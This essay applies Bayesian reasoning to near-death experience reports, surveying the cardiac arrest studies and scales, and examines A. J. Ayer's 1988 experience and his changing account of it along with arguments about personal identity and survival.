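# Should near-death experiences change beliefs about an afterlife? The Bayesian case for a small update

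## Near-death experiences, cardiac arrest and degrees of belief

A near-death experience is a vivid experience that people report after coming close to death or believing they had. People often describe a bright light, a sense of leaving the body, or meetings with other beings. Albert Heim, a Swiss geologist who had survived a fall in the Alps, published his own account and a collection of similar ones in 1892. The psychiatrist Raymond Moody popularized the subject in 1975 with his book *Life After Life*. Doctors, neuroscientists and philosophers have argued ever since over what causes these experiences and whether anyone can learn from them what happens after death.

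Hardly anyone doubts that near-death experiences occur, but people disagree about what to infer from them. "People who report an experience really did experience something," the neuroscientist Charlotte Martial says in Scientific American's *Lifting the Veil on Near-Death Experiences*. Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025), who think the reports challenge the view that the brain produces consciousness, write in *Near-Death Experiences* that many people who have had such an experience come away with a much stronger belief in life after death. By contrast, the philosopher A. J. Ayer wrote in 1988 that his own experience had only "slightly weakened" his conviction that death would be the end of him. To judge which reaction the evidence justifies, we need some facts about the reports and an account of when evidence should change a belief.

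### What people report

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Afterlife* entry lists typical elements of near-death experiences, including a sense of being dead, peace and freedom from pain, a view of one's body from outside, a dark tunnel leading towards intense light, "beings of light" who may be dead friends or relatives, and a review of one's life. Few reports contain all of these. The details also vary with time and place. Judgment and damnation are prominent in medieval accounts but play little part in modern Western ones. Western experiencers often meet a guide who advises them to go back to life, while some in India learn that they were brought to the afterlife through a clerical error.

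Figures for how common each element of a near-death experience is come mostly from hospital studies of cardiac arrest survivors. Kovoor, Santhosh and colleagues (2024) reviewed eleven such studies in *Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest*. In a 2003 American study, 85% of those with a near-death experience reported a feeling of peace, 70% a surrounding light and 70% a sense of being outside the body. In a 2001 Dutch study, which used different questions, 56% reported positive emotions, half an awareness of being dead, and 32% a meeting with someone who had died. Kovoor and colleagues warn that such results tend to repeat the questionnaire's language instead of the patient's own. Nine of the eleven studies used the same questionnaire, so some of the similarity between reports may come from the questionnaire itself.

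Some near-death experiences are frightening. Michael, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *The central clinical relevance of near-death experiences in acute care contexts*, put the share of distressing experiences at 14% or more, and suspect that response bias makes this figure too low. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, sort them by content. In the most common type, the person meets the familiar light, tunnel or beings but finds them terrifying. A hell with threatening figures is less common, and an empty void in which the person seems not to exist is the least common. Anyone who interprets the pleasant experiences as glimpses of an afterlife also has to decide how to interpret the frightening ones.

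Researchers have found no biological signature of near-death experiences, so they identify them by questionnaire. Martial and colleagues regard the Near-Death Experience Content scale, or NDE-C, as the most robust instrument now available. Its 20 items, described in *Losing the Self in Near-Death Experiences*, include speeded thoughts, altered time, leaving the body, sudden understanding, encounters, a point of no return and a bright light. The person rates each item from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), for a maximum of 80, and a total of 27 or more counts as a near-death experience. Someone who rates nine items "strongly", at 3 points each, reaches 27 even if the rest are 0, while someone who rates all twenty "slightly" scores only 20.

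Most published figures rest on an older scale that the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson introduced in 1983, with 16 items and a cut-off of 7 points out of 32. The choice of cut-off can change a result severalfold. In an Austrian study, *Lapses of the Heart*, only 5 of 126 cardiac arrest survivors (4%) reached 7 points. The researchers suspected that the scale was missing something and added 15 more patients who had detailed recollections from around the time of the arrest. Kovoor and colleagues list the study in their table with 20 cases, or 15.9%. The reported incidence for the Dutch study of 344 patients also varies. The review gives 18%, using a broad definition, while Greyson (2003), in *Incidence and correlates of near-death experiences in a cardiac care unit*, gives 12%.

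### How often it happens

The most useful figures come from prospective studies, in which researchers enrol patients after a medical emergency and ask all of them what they remember, instead of waiting for people with a story to come forward. Martial and colleagues put the incidence of near-death experiences in these studies at 10–23% after cardiac arrest, 15% after a long stay in intensive care and 3% after traumatic brain injury. The intensive care figure comes from *Incidence of near-death experiences in patients surviving a prolonged critical illness* (2023), in which Rousseau, Dams and colleagues interviewed 126 people who had spent more than a week in intensive care. The interviews typically took place five days after discharge from the unit, and 19 people reached the cut-off on Greyson's scale.

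Kovoor and colleagues give a wider range for cardiac arrest, from 6.3% to 39.3%, and conclude that more than a third of patients may have a near-death experience. The top of that range does not support that conclusion. It comes from *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023), a study at 25 hospitals in which 11 of 28 patients had some memory that suggested consciousness. The 11 include patients with dream-like memories or memories of waking up during or after resuscitation. Six of the 28, or 21.4%, had what Parnia and colleagues call a transcendent recalled experience of death, which is the kind of experience at issue here.

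The same study began with 567 cardiac arrests in hospital. Only 53 patients survived, and 28 of those completed an interview. The six reports are therefore drawn from 567 cardiac arrests, and nobody can know what the patients who were not interviewed would have reported.

Most survivors report no near-death experience, and 17 of the 28 in this study reported no memory suggesting consciousness. However, Michael and colleagues point out that sedatives such as propofol can suppress memory, so more patients may have had an experience than can recall one. An interviewer cannot tell whether a patient experienced nothing or forgot the experience.

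A person does not have to be dying to have a near-death experience. *Prevalence of near-death experiences in people with and without REM sleep intrusion* describes an online survey of 1,034 lay people, in which 289 claimed to have had a near-death experience and 106 of those reached the cut-off on Greyson's scale. Of the 289, 45% did not think their lives had truly been in danger, and the proportion was similar whether or not they reached the cut-off. The definition therefore has to include people who only believed themselves close to death, and "near-death experience" names a type of experience, whatever the state of the body at the time.

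Another weakness of such surveys is the age of the memories. The visual artist and researcher France Lerner and her colleagues recently asked 50 experiencers to draw the spaces they remembered. The experiences had happened a median of about 15 years earlier, and some almost 80 years earlier, according to Nautilus' *The Shapes and Colors of a Near-Death Experience* (2026). Hospital interviews within days of the event avoid most of that delay, but their samples are very small.

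### The heart, the cortex and the brain

People who survive a cardiac arrest often say they died, and some medical writers still call the condition "clinical death". The term conflates events that happen minutes apart, only some of which doctors can reverse.

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping and blood no longer reaches the brain, which has almost no reserve. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* (Shemie and Gardiner, 2018) reports that a person whose circulation stops abruptly loses consciousness within 30 seconds. The electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, goes flat in the same period. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling*, a commentary on the recording of a single dying patient, cites earlier research in which activity began to fall after about 8 seconds and the trace was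 flat after 15 to 18 seconds.

Brain cells can still be alive when the EEG is flat. *What happens in the brain when we die?* describes an experiment that recorded from inside single neurons in rodents during a flat EEG. Neurons in the hippocampus and the thalamus were silent but fired when the experimenters injected a current, and the experimenters took the cells to be dormant. EEG electrodes also pick up activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and may miss activity in the brainstem underneath. A flat EEG can therefore establish at most that there is no measurable cortical activity, and this loss is reversible if blood returns soon enough.

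Brain death comes later, and Shemie and Gardiner define it as the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness and of all brainstem functions. Doctors commonly say that a brain at normal temperature cannot recover normal function after more than 8 to 10 minutes without any blood flow, but Shemie and Gardiner add that the limit in humans depends on the conditions around the arrest and that nobody has established it. Resuscitation complicates the timing further because chest compressions push some blood to the brain while the heart is still failing. Parnia and colleagues recorded normal EEG rhythms emerging as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation.

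In this definition, a loss is "permanent" if it will not in fact reverse, for instance because the doctors have decided against resuscitation, whereas an "irreversible" loss is one that nothing could reverse. Most doctors who declare a death use the permanence standard. Shemie and Gardiner conclude from this that any measure that restores oxygenated blood to the brain invalidates the declaration.

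By that standard, nobody who has reported a near-death experience had died. Martial and colleagues make the same point when they call these experiences survived events by definition, and the person must also recover well enough to store the memory, retrieve it and put it into words. All the reports therefore come from people whose brains recovered, while most readers are interested in a claim about people whose brains do not recover. Evidence from one group can still bear on the other, just as astronomers can learn about places they cannot visit, but this requires an inference whose strength has to be assessed.

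### Credence and Bayes' rule

A person can think an afterlife unlikely without ruling it out. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence and write it as a probability between 0 and 1. The survival hypothesis is that a person's consciousness continues after permanent bodily death, and the extinction hypothesis is that it ends for good at death. A person's credence before considering a piece of evidence is called the prior, and their credence afterwards is called the posterior.

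The arithmetic is easier in odds. A credence of 0.2 in one of two rival claims leaves 0.8 for the other, which makes odds of 1 to 4. A rule named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes then gives the effect of the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule that posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio follows from the definition of conditional probability. The posterior probability of a hypothesis equals its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this equation for one hypothesis by the same equation for the other cancels the overall probability of the evidence.

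Suppose that a colleague drives to work four days in five, whatever the weather, and otherwise takes the train. One rainy morning she walks in with a wet umbrella. On rainy days she would have a wet umbrella nine times in ten if she took the train, because the walk from the station is long, but only three times in ten if she drove, because the car park is close to the door. The likelihood ratio in favour of the train is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of 3 to 4, so the credence that she took the train rises from 20% to about 43%, and she still probably drove.

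If the car park is closed, drivers have to walk as far as train passengers do, and she would arrive with a wet umbrella nine times in ten whether she drove or took the train. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the credence stays at 20%. It makes no difference how wet the umbrella is, or how certain everyone is of having seen it, because evidence changes a credence only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

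An update can also be real but small. If she would have a wet umbrella with probability 0.9 after the train and 0.8 after the drive, the ratio is 1.125 and the credence rises from 20% to 22%. If the ratio is 3, as before, but she takes the train only one day in a thousand, the credence rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Someone who thinks near-death reports deserve only a slight shift might believe that the reports discriminate poorly between the hypotheses, or that survival was very improbable to begin with.

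If an observation counts as evidence for a hypothesis, its absence must count against that hypothesis. In the original example, arriving without a wet umbrella has a probability of 0.1 after the train and 0.7 after the drive, so it would lower the credence in the train from 20% to about 3%. Similarly, if a vivid report from a cardiac arrest survivor favours the survival hypothesis, then a survivor with nothing to report counts at least a little against it, and most survivors have nothing to report.

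A listener has only the revived patient's report of peace, a light and leaving the body. The vividness of the story and the sincerity of the teller matter only to the extent that an afterlife would make them more or less likely. If a brain short of oxygen would produce the same stories whether or not anything follows death, hearing them should not change the listener's belief in an afterlife.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes the two sides as close to an impasse, with different worldviews behind them. Bayes' rule helps to locate this kind of disagreement, though it does not remove it. Two people with very different priors can accept the same likelihood ratio, multiply their odds by the same factor, and still end far apart without either having made a mistake. Besides their priors, they can debate the likelihood ratio for a near-death report, which determines how far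 the report should move their odds.

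## A. J. Ayer's cardiac arrest and what he concluded from it

Alfred Jules Ayer (1910–1989) was one of the best-known British philosophers of his time and a lifelong opponent of religion. At 25 he published *Language, Truth and Logic*, in which he argued that statements about God are meaningless, and so neither true nor false. Tartaglia observes in *Ayer and the Meaning of Life* that this stance later softened enough that Ayer was happy to call himself an atheist. In 1988 he wrote about his own cardiac arrest twice within seven weeks and reached different conclusions. He set out his premises, so readers can check which conclusion follows from them.

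### The red light and the ministers of space

Ayer described his cardiac arrest in *What I Saw When I Was Dead*, which the Sunday Telegraph published on 28 August 1988. He was 77 and in intensive care with pneumonia at University College Hospital in London. One evening he choked on a slice of smoked salmon and his heart stopped. *A.J. Ayer Was Nicer After He Died* (Piippo, 2010) gives the date as 6 June. The ward sister and the doctor later told Ayer that he had died for four minutes, in the sense that his heart had stopped. The doctor warned Ayer's son Nicholas that his father would probably not recover, and that even if he survived, his mind would probably not recover.

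Ayer recovered quickly. His first words were "You are all mad", and he could not say afterwards what he had meant. Several hours later he woke to find a French friend at his bedside and told her, in rapid French, that he had been dead, that he had failed to cross the river at his first attempt but succeeded at his second, and that his thoughts had become persons. He attributed the river to his classical education, since in Greek mythology the dead cross the Styx to reach Hades. By the time he wrote the article he no longer remembered any crossing, but he still had one memory, which he called very vivid.

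In it he faced an exceedingly bright red light, which hurt even when he turned away. He was aware that this light governed the universe. Two of its ministers were in charge of space and had recently inspected it, but had done the job badly. As a result, space was slightly out of joint, like a badly fitting jigsaw puzzle, and the laws of nature had stopped working properly. Ayer felt that he had to put this right, partly because he expected the light to go out once order returned. He could not find the ministers of space, but it occurred to him that physicists since Einstein had treated space and time as a single whole, so he might fix space by operating on time. He hailed the ministers of time, who were nearby, but got no answer. He walked up and down waving his watch at them and grew more and more desperate until the experience ended.

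The light and the beings are standard in near-death experiences, but much of the rest of Ayer's account is unusual. He reported no peace, no view of his own body and no dead relatives, and he spent the experience trying to repair the laws of physics. *What I Saw When I Was Dead* (Patheos, 2018), by a religious blogger who has read hundreds of near-death accounts, leans towards calling Ayer's experience a delusion because his account is so feverish and so unlike the others.

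### The argument of August 1988

Ayer's reasoning takes up only a few paragraphs of the article. Its steps are these:

1. The experience may well have been delusive.
2. Another survivor's memory of a red light is a slight indication that it was veridical, meaning that he had perceived something real.
3. If it was veridical, it is rather strong evidence that death does not put an end to consciousness.
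4. However, a stopped heart does not entail a stopped brain, and the evidence that thought depends on the brain is very strong. Most probably, then, his brain went on working.
5. His conviction that death will be the end of him is slightly weaker than it was.

The other survivor was the French friend's mother, whose heart had stopped many years before. When her daughter asked what it had been like, she said that all she remembered was that she must stay close to the red light. Ayer was right to call this evidence slight. He heard it secondhand, and he does not record when the daughter asked or whether her mother had heard his story by then. The two memories also share little except the colour of the light, since the mother felt she had to stay near hers and Ayer wanted to put his out. Two brains short of blood might also produce the same red light without any real light being there.

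The step from "veridical" to "death does not end consciousness" is harder to assess, because Ayer conflates the question of whether the red light and its ministers exist with the question of whether he was conscious while his brain was not working. Even a pure hallucination would be remarkable evidence about consciousness if it happened while his brain was completely shut down. A genuine glimpse of the government of the universe would be much weaker evidence for his own survival if his brain was working at the time. The state of his brain therefore matters most to the question of survival, while the coincidence of the red lights bears mainly on whether the light exists.

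Ayer saw part of this problem. He wrote that a person can meet one criterion for being dead without meeting another. In his third step, "death" can only mean the stopping of the heart, since that is all that had happened to him. Someone can stay conscious while their heart is stopped and still cease to exist when their brain dies.

Ayer's preferred explanation, that his brain "continued to function" during the four minutes his heart was stopped, also has a weakness. People lose consciousness very soon after the heart stops, so ordinary brain function for that long would be surprising unless chest compressions were supplying the brain with blood. But a skeptic about an afterlife does not need this explanation. The New World's *Everyday philosophy* points to a possibility Ayer did not consider, that the experience came before his heart stopped or while he was regaining consciousness. Several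 hours passed between his revival and the first conversation he could remember, which is plenty of time for a dream, and nothing in the story establishes when the experience happened.

Ayer added that none of this had weakened his conviction that there is no god. He called it a prevalent fallacy that proof of an afterlife would also prove a deity, and he named two Cambridge philosophers who were atheists and yet took survival seriously. J. M. E. McTaggart was certain of it, and C. D. Broad put its probability at about 50%. Ayer was right that survival would not prove a god, but the point fits his own case badly. If he met anything, it was a light that governed the universe, so any rise in the probability that the experience was veridical should also have raised the probability that something governs the universe. He could have replied that a governor whose ministers were so incompetent hardly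 counts as a god, or that only part of the experience might have been veridical, but he made neither reply.

### The postscript of October 1988

According to Slater's *Alfred Jules Ayer (1910-1989)*, the article caused so much talk that Ayer felt obliged to answer his critics. The headline probably added to the talk. Ayer had wanted to call the piece "That undiscovered country", after Hamlet's phrase for death, but it was given a lurid title instead, for which MacFarlane blames a sub-editor in *A.J. Ayer (1910-1989)*.

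On 15 October The Spectator printed Ayer's *Postscript to a Postmortem*. He wrote that his main purpose was not to retract anything, but that his careless sentence saying his experiences had slightly weakened his conviction was "literally false as it stands". "They have not and never did weaken that conviction," he wrote. He had been anxious to appear undogmatic. His experiences had weakened his "inflexible attitude" towards the belief. Previously he had been interested in the subject only to expose the defects in other people's arguments for survival. Now he thought the various possibilities were worth examining for their own sake. He had not meant to suggest that his enquiry had raised the low probability of any of them, "even if it were granted that they had any probability at all".

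In August, Ayer had not bothered to stress that his brain had kept working during the arrest, because he thought it was obvious. He now stressed it, and added that no other hypothesis came "anywhere near to superseding it".

Commentators differ over how much Ayer was taking back. Tartaglia thinks that he backtracked "with evident embarrassment" and had no need to. He notes that the August article dwells on Broad, a philosopher Ayer respected who gave survival a good chance. *What Ayer Saw When He Was Dead* (2004), published in *Philosophy*, argues that Ayer's beliefs about religion and the supernatural stayed substantially the same, "if more ambivalently expressed". Nobody can now settle what he privately felt, but a reader can work out whether his stated premises allow him to leave his beliefs unchanged.

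### Whether the conviction could have stayed the same

The tool for this is the rule of total probability. Either Ayer's experience was veridical or it was delusive, so his credence in survival has to be an average of the credence he would have in each case, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(survival) = P(survival if veridical) × P(veridical) + P(survival if delusive) × P(delusive)

Ayer gave no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose that before hearing about his friend's mother, he gives a 1% chance that his experience was veridical. He thinks survival is 70% likely if it was, which seems a fair reading of "rather strong evidence", and 2% likely if it was delusive. His credence in survival is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 2.68%. Suppose that hearing about the mother's red light then doubles the chance that his experience was veridical, to 2%.

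| | Chance that the experience was veridical | Survival if veridical | Survival if delusive | Credence in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mother's memory | 1% | 70% | 2% | 2.68% |
| After it | 2% | 70% | 2% | 3.36% |
| After it, with an exact offset | 2% | 36% | 2% | 2.68% |

His conviction that death is the end drops from 97.32% to 96.64%, which "slightly weakened" describes well. The size of the drop is the rise in the probability that his experience was veridical (one percentage point) times the gap between the two conditional credences (68 points). As long as the mother's memory bears on survival only through whether Ayer's light was real, the change is zero only if one of those two factors is zero.

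Ayer could therefore have defended the October position by denying that there was any gap. If his brain was working throughout, even a veridical experience would be almost no evidence about what happens when the brain is gone. With 3% in place of 70%, the mother's memory would raise his credence in survival from 2.01% to 2.02%. That view is reasonable, and probably better than the one he took in August, but it means giving up the claim that a veridical experience would be rather strong evidence. In October he withdrew only his conclusion, not that claim or the "slight indication".

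Another defence is that something else offset the news of the red light. Suppose that Ayer had learned, at the same time, a fact about the brain that cut his credence in survival given a veridical experience from 70% to 36%. The two changes would then cancel exactly, as in the last row of the table. Between the two articles someone did tell him, "rightly or wrongly", that his brain could not have functioned on its own for much longer than four minutes without damage. This might count as such a fact, since it places his arrest within the time that a brain can survive. But he learned it too late to explain why his conviction "never did" weaken, because that claim also covers August. An exact cancellation would also be an unlikely coincidence, since one should expect opposing considerations to leave a small net change.

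Stressing that no rival comes near the brain hypothesis does not help either. That claim only ranks the hypotheses, and the leading one can become slightly less probable and still be far ahead. In the example, its probability falls by less than one percentage point, and it remains overwhelmingly favoured.

A person whose credence in survival is exactly zero, perhaps because he thinks the idea contradicts itself, will stay at zero whatever he learns. Ayer hints at this position in his aside about whether the possibilities had "any probability at all", but he does not develop it, and his own credence seems to have been low rather than zero. In the same article he writes that there is no reason in principle why a series of experiences should not continue after it has ceased to be associated with a particular body. Tartaglia reports that in an essay from shortly before the arrest, Ayer had granted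 that an afterlife was possible, provided it met the conditions of John Locke's account of personal identity, though he still expected death to end his existence.

Ayer's August conclusion therefore follows from his August premises, and he would have to drop one of those premises to support his October denial. It would be unfair to make much of this, because nobody can tell by introspection whether they are 97.3% or 96.6% sure of something, and a person who has noticed no change may naturally report that there was none.

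### Becoming readier to inquire

The other half of the postscript is more defensible. Ayer claimed that his attitude to a belief had changed while the strength of the belief had not. This is possible because a credence and a willingness to investigate are different things. Whether to inquire is a choice, as Pettigrew (2024) emphasizes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, and it depends on what a person cares about and what the inquiry would require. It also depends on how far the credence might move, which the credence alone does not determine.

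A gambler has two coins. She knows that one is fair, so her credence that it will land heads is 50%. She knows that the other is a trick coin that lands on one particular side nine times in ten, but she has no idea which side, so her credence that it will land heads is also 50%. She tosses each coin once, and both land heads. Her credence that the fair coin will land heads on the next toss is still 50%. For the trick coin, heads was nine times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so she is now 90% sure that it favours heads. Her credence that it will land heads on the next toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

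Philosophers call this a difference in resilience, meaning how little a credence would move if further evidence came in. The 50% for the fair coin is highly resilient, but the 50% for the trick coin is not. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone choosing between two equal probabilities should prefer the one that rests on more knowledge, and found the question "highly perplexing" (quoted in Torsell, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, 2024).

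Ayer had raised a version of this problem himself. In a 1957 paper he imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts. On the theory Ayer was attacking, probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence, so both figures are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the figure with more evidence behind it. The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1967, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931.

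Good proved that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers the expected payoff for someone who maximizes expected utility, because they can then choose the best option for each possible result instead of one option for all of them. If the gambler wins £10 for calling a toss correctly, she can expect £5 on either coin. A free trial toss of the fair coin adds nothing. A trial toss of the trick coin lets her call whichever side has just come up, which raises her expected winnings to £8.20. She should therefore pay up to £3.20 to see the trick coin tossed once and nothing to see the fair one, even though her credence in heads is 50% for both.

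Pettigrew describes a parallel theorem about accuracy by the philosopher Graham Oddie. According to this theorem, gathering evidence never makes a person's credences less accurate in expectation and often makes them more accurate. So evidence can be worth having even when no bet depends on it, as with most people's curiosity about death. But Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false, and that gathering evidence before acting is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

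None of this requires the gambler to change her credence before she looks. She expects the trial toss to move it to 82% or 18% with equal probability, and these average to the 50% she already has. The same holds for a low credence. Suppose someone gives survival a 2% chance and learns of a study that has one chance in nine of raising this to 10% and eight chances in nine of lowering it to 1%. The average is still 2%, so that remains the right credence until they read the study, though it may be well worth reading.

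Ayer's attitude may have changed because he realized, after a fright, that he had studied arguments for survival only to refute them, and that his low credence rested on less investigation than he had supposed. This would have given him reason to look further, but not yet reason to expect the answer to be yes. The New World reads the postscript along these lines. It is also possible that the evidence did not strike him, and that a 77-year-old who had nearly died simply found the subject more interesting. Both explanations are compatible with a fixed credence.

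An "inflexible" attitude is a fault only if it ignores relevant evidence. A gambler should keep his credence in heads at 50% for a coin he knows is fair, because he already knows everything relevant except the result. But if he kept it at 50% for a trick coin of unknown bias after ten heads in a row, he would be ignoring evidence. If Ayer's old attitude ignored evidence in this way, he was right to give it up, however likely he thought survival after death was.

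Ayer's new openness led him to philosophical questions about survival. Most of the postscript considers what a surviving person could consist of: a series of experiences with no body, a resurrected body, or a new body in a later life. This kind of inquiry can change the prior probability someone gives to a version of survival by showing that it makes more or less sense than they had thought. But it produces no observations, so it can't make the red light Ayer reported seeing stronger evidence for an afterlife.

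### The doctor's story

A different account of Ayer's experience surfaced nearly thirteen years later. The quotation collection *Alfred Jules Ayer* traces it to William Cash's article "Did atheist philosopher see God when he 'died'?", published in Canada's National Post on 3 March 2001. Cash's source was Jeremy George, a doctor who had looked after Ayer in hospital and had been a student at his Oxford college. George said he had discreetly asked Ayer what the experience had been like, and that Ayer looked sheepish and replied, "I saw a Divine Being", adding that he was afraid he would have to revise all his books and opinions. When George later read Ayer's newspaper article, he was surprised that Ayer had left this out.

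George's account is some evidence, since he was there and had no obvious philosophical agenda. Piippo quotes him as saying that he was not very familiar with Ayer's philosophy at the time, so he did not immediately see the remark's significance. Ayer also admitted that a wish to appear undogmatic had influenced one sentence of his article, so other considerations may have influenced what he left out.

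However, the story rests on one man's memory of a private conversation, published long after the event. Ayer had died in June 1989 and could not reply. The remark also contradicts what he wrote in 1988. In August he insisted that he was still an atheist, and in October that even his view of death had not changed. According to JewAge's *A. J. Ayer*, his son Nicholas said that Ayer had never mentioned a divine being to him, but also that he had long found something "possibly suspect" in the published version. Patheos repeats the son's suspicion but leaves out that he had never heard the story. Christianity Today has since offered the story to preachers as a sermon illustration.

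George and Ayer may also have been describing the same thing. A light that governs the universe through ministers is not far from a divine being, and a patient who had just woken up might easily have called it one, or a listener remembered it as one. Nor can one exclude a joke. Ayer liked to tease people about the next world, and by his own account he once asked a devoutly Christian colleague, Alfred Ewing, what he most looked forward to there. (Ewing replied that God would tell him whether there are a priori propositions.)

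People who believe the doctor sometimes point to a change in Ayer's character. His wife, Dee Wells, said that he became much nicer after the cardiac arrest, less boastful and more interested in other people. Piippo adds that Ayer spent many hours with Frederick Copleston, the Jesuit philosopher he had once debated on the existence of God. The philosopher Ted Honderich saw no conversion, and wrote in a tribute quoted by Slater that Ayer in his last days "was in no danger of succumbing to nonsense". A brush with death might well make a man kinder whether or not there is an afterlife, so the change in Ayer is weak evidence for one.

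Even if George remembered the conversation correctly, it would mainly cast doubt on Ayer's candour, because he would have told his doctor something stronger than he told his readers. It would do less to support an afterlife, because a vivid hallucination can shake a man as much as meeting God would, and he may say the same things to his doctor in either case.

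## What the survival hypothesis says and what it predicts

Ayer's doctor remembered him talking about a divine being, while Ayer's own articles were mostly about whether death would be the end of him. These are separate questions, and a near-death report could bear on one without bearing on the other. Discussions of such reports often run together four claims:

1. Someone was conscious during a cardiac arrest.
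2. Consciousness can occur without a working brain.
3. A person survives permanent death.
4. There is a god.

Each of these could be true even if the next one is false.

A patient can be conscious during a cardiac arrest because her brain is still working. Ayer thought his brain had kept working, so he could accept that he had been conscious during the arrest without accepting that anyone can be conscious without a brain.

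Consciousness without a working brain would not be enough for survival either. Suppose a mind could continue for ten minutes after its brain stopped and then fade away. A patient revived after five minutes would give the same report as she would if minds lasted for ever. Near-death reports cannot distinguish these possibilities, because everyone who gives one was revived early.

Ayer denied that survival would prove a god exists. He saw no good reason to believe that a god created or presides over this world, and so no good reason to believe it of the next. He allowed that someone who reached the next world might find evidence of a god there, but nobody can count on that evidence before having it. The two atheists he cited had other reasons for taking survival seriously. McTaggart's metaphysics implied that what we perceive as material objects are really souls, eternally viewing one another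 with something like love. Broad was impressed by psychical research, and Ayer inferred that the testimony of mediums had persuaded him. Broad thought that this world was very nasty and that there was a fair chance the next was worse.

A later claim on the list can also be true when the earlier ones are false. A god might bring a dead person back by rebuilding her body, including her brain, and she would then have survived but never been conscious without a brain. A god might also exist and let everyone die permanently.

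### What would make it the same person

A revived patient has the same body and brain as before, so nobody doubts that she is the person whose heart stopped. Identity is no longer obvious if she dies permanently. For her to survive that death, some later experience would have to be hers, not just like hers. Philosophers have proposed that a soul, a stream of experiences or the body could make it hers.

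If each person is an immaterial soul, she survives as long as her soul does. One objection is that nobody can perceive a soul, so nobody could judge whether today's soul is the same one as yesterday's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Hasker replies that this confuses what it is for a soul to be the same with how anyone could tell. Another worry, which goes back to Kant, is that one soul might constantly replace another without anyone noticing, each passing on its memories. But material bodies could also be replaced unnoticed, and people do not usually doubt that bodies persist for that reason.

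Ayer did not believe in souls. He was attracted to David Hume and William James's view that a person is a series of experiences linked by memory, but he could not find the relation that makes a set of experiences one person's. He thought memory was necessary but not sufficient, and after long study he reluctantly resorted to the body to explain what makes experiences belong to the same person. In October Ayer raised another difficulty. Whatever the relation is, experiences could fail to stand in it, so there could be experiences that belonged to nobody. On this view, even proof that experiences continue after a death would not prove that the dead person was having them.

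The Christian doctrine of resurrection makes the body the link between the person who died and the person who lives again. Peter van Inwagen, a Christian, illustrates the difficulty with a story about monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit that a rival sect burned it in 457, but say that God re-created it in 458. Van Inwagen answers that God could have made a perfect duplicate, but Augustine's hand would never have touched it. The same objection applies to a re-created person. And if God could make one copy, he could make two, which could not both be the original. Van Inwagen suggested that God might instead remove each body, or just the brain, at the moment of death and leave a replica to rot, though he meant only to show that bodily resurrection was logically possible. Dean Zimmerman suggested that every particle of a dying body might split in two,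 so that one set of particles carries on the person's life elsewhere while the other becomes the corpse.

Ayer thought reincarnation had an advantage over resurrection, since it needs neither a rebuilt body nor another world. He imagined many people remembering the lives of the dead in such detail that they seemed to have lived those lives, though he did not claim this had ever happened. In *Animula*, a letter to The Spectator, the philosopher Antony Flew (1988) objected that someone with Ayer's memories would be Ayer only if a spiritual substance had entered a second body, and Ayer did not believe in spiritual substances. In *Unspiritual Ayer*, Ayer (1988) replied that nothing would have to move from one body to another. People could say either that the dead person had been reborn or that it is possible to remember experiences one never had, and choosing between these would be a decision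 about words, not a discovery.

Ayer answers the charge of inconsistency, but his reply offers little to anyone who hopes to survive death. Someone with that hope wants to know whether she will have any experiences after she dies, and other people's later decisions about the word "person" do not seem to settle that. If Ayer is right, evidence could show that the memories were accurate and still leave her survival undecided.

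### Three routes from near-death reports to an afterlife

Baker-Hytch (2025), in *Glimpses into the Great Beyond?*, sets out three routes from near-death reports to an afterlife. Each is a chain of steps that he regards as probable but not certain:

1. Patients had near-death experiences during long cardiac arrests. So strong dualism is true. So there is an afterlife.
2. Patients accurately described events beyond the reach of their senses. So paranormal perception occurs. So the heavenly scenes they described are real too.
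3. Patients accurately described events beyond the reach of their senses. So paranormal perception occurs. So strong dualism is true. So there is an afterlife.

Baker-Hytch argues that each route should raise a person's credence in an afterlife, and that at least two of them give moderately strong support. He does not say how probable an afterlife is to begin with.

The argument from long cardiac arrests depends on when the experience happened. Baker-Hytch argues that a long arrest stops the cortical activity that neuroscientists expect to find in a conscious person, yet many patients report experiences more lucid than waking life. One genuine case would be enough, even if most of the reports were mistaken. He grants that neuroscientists may be wrong about how much activity consciousness requires. His evidence that the experience happened during the shutdown, rather than just before or after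 it, comes partly from reported details that someone else later confirmed. The other two arguments use some of the same corroborated reports, so the three are not independent.

Baker-Hytch thinks the most promising argument is the one for trusting the heavenly scenes, because it depends neither on dualism nor on the state of the brain. His principle is that if the parts of a story we can check are accurate, we should put more trust in the parts we can't check, as detectives do with witnesses. This is reasonable when a witness saw everything they describe, but a near-death experience might mix perception with invention. Baker-Hytch compares sounds that reach an unconscious patient to a fire alarm that makes a sleeper dream of a burning house. The sleeper hears a real alarm, but that doesn't make the rest of the dream accurate. Similarly, a brain with paranormal perception might still make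 up the heavenly scenes.

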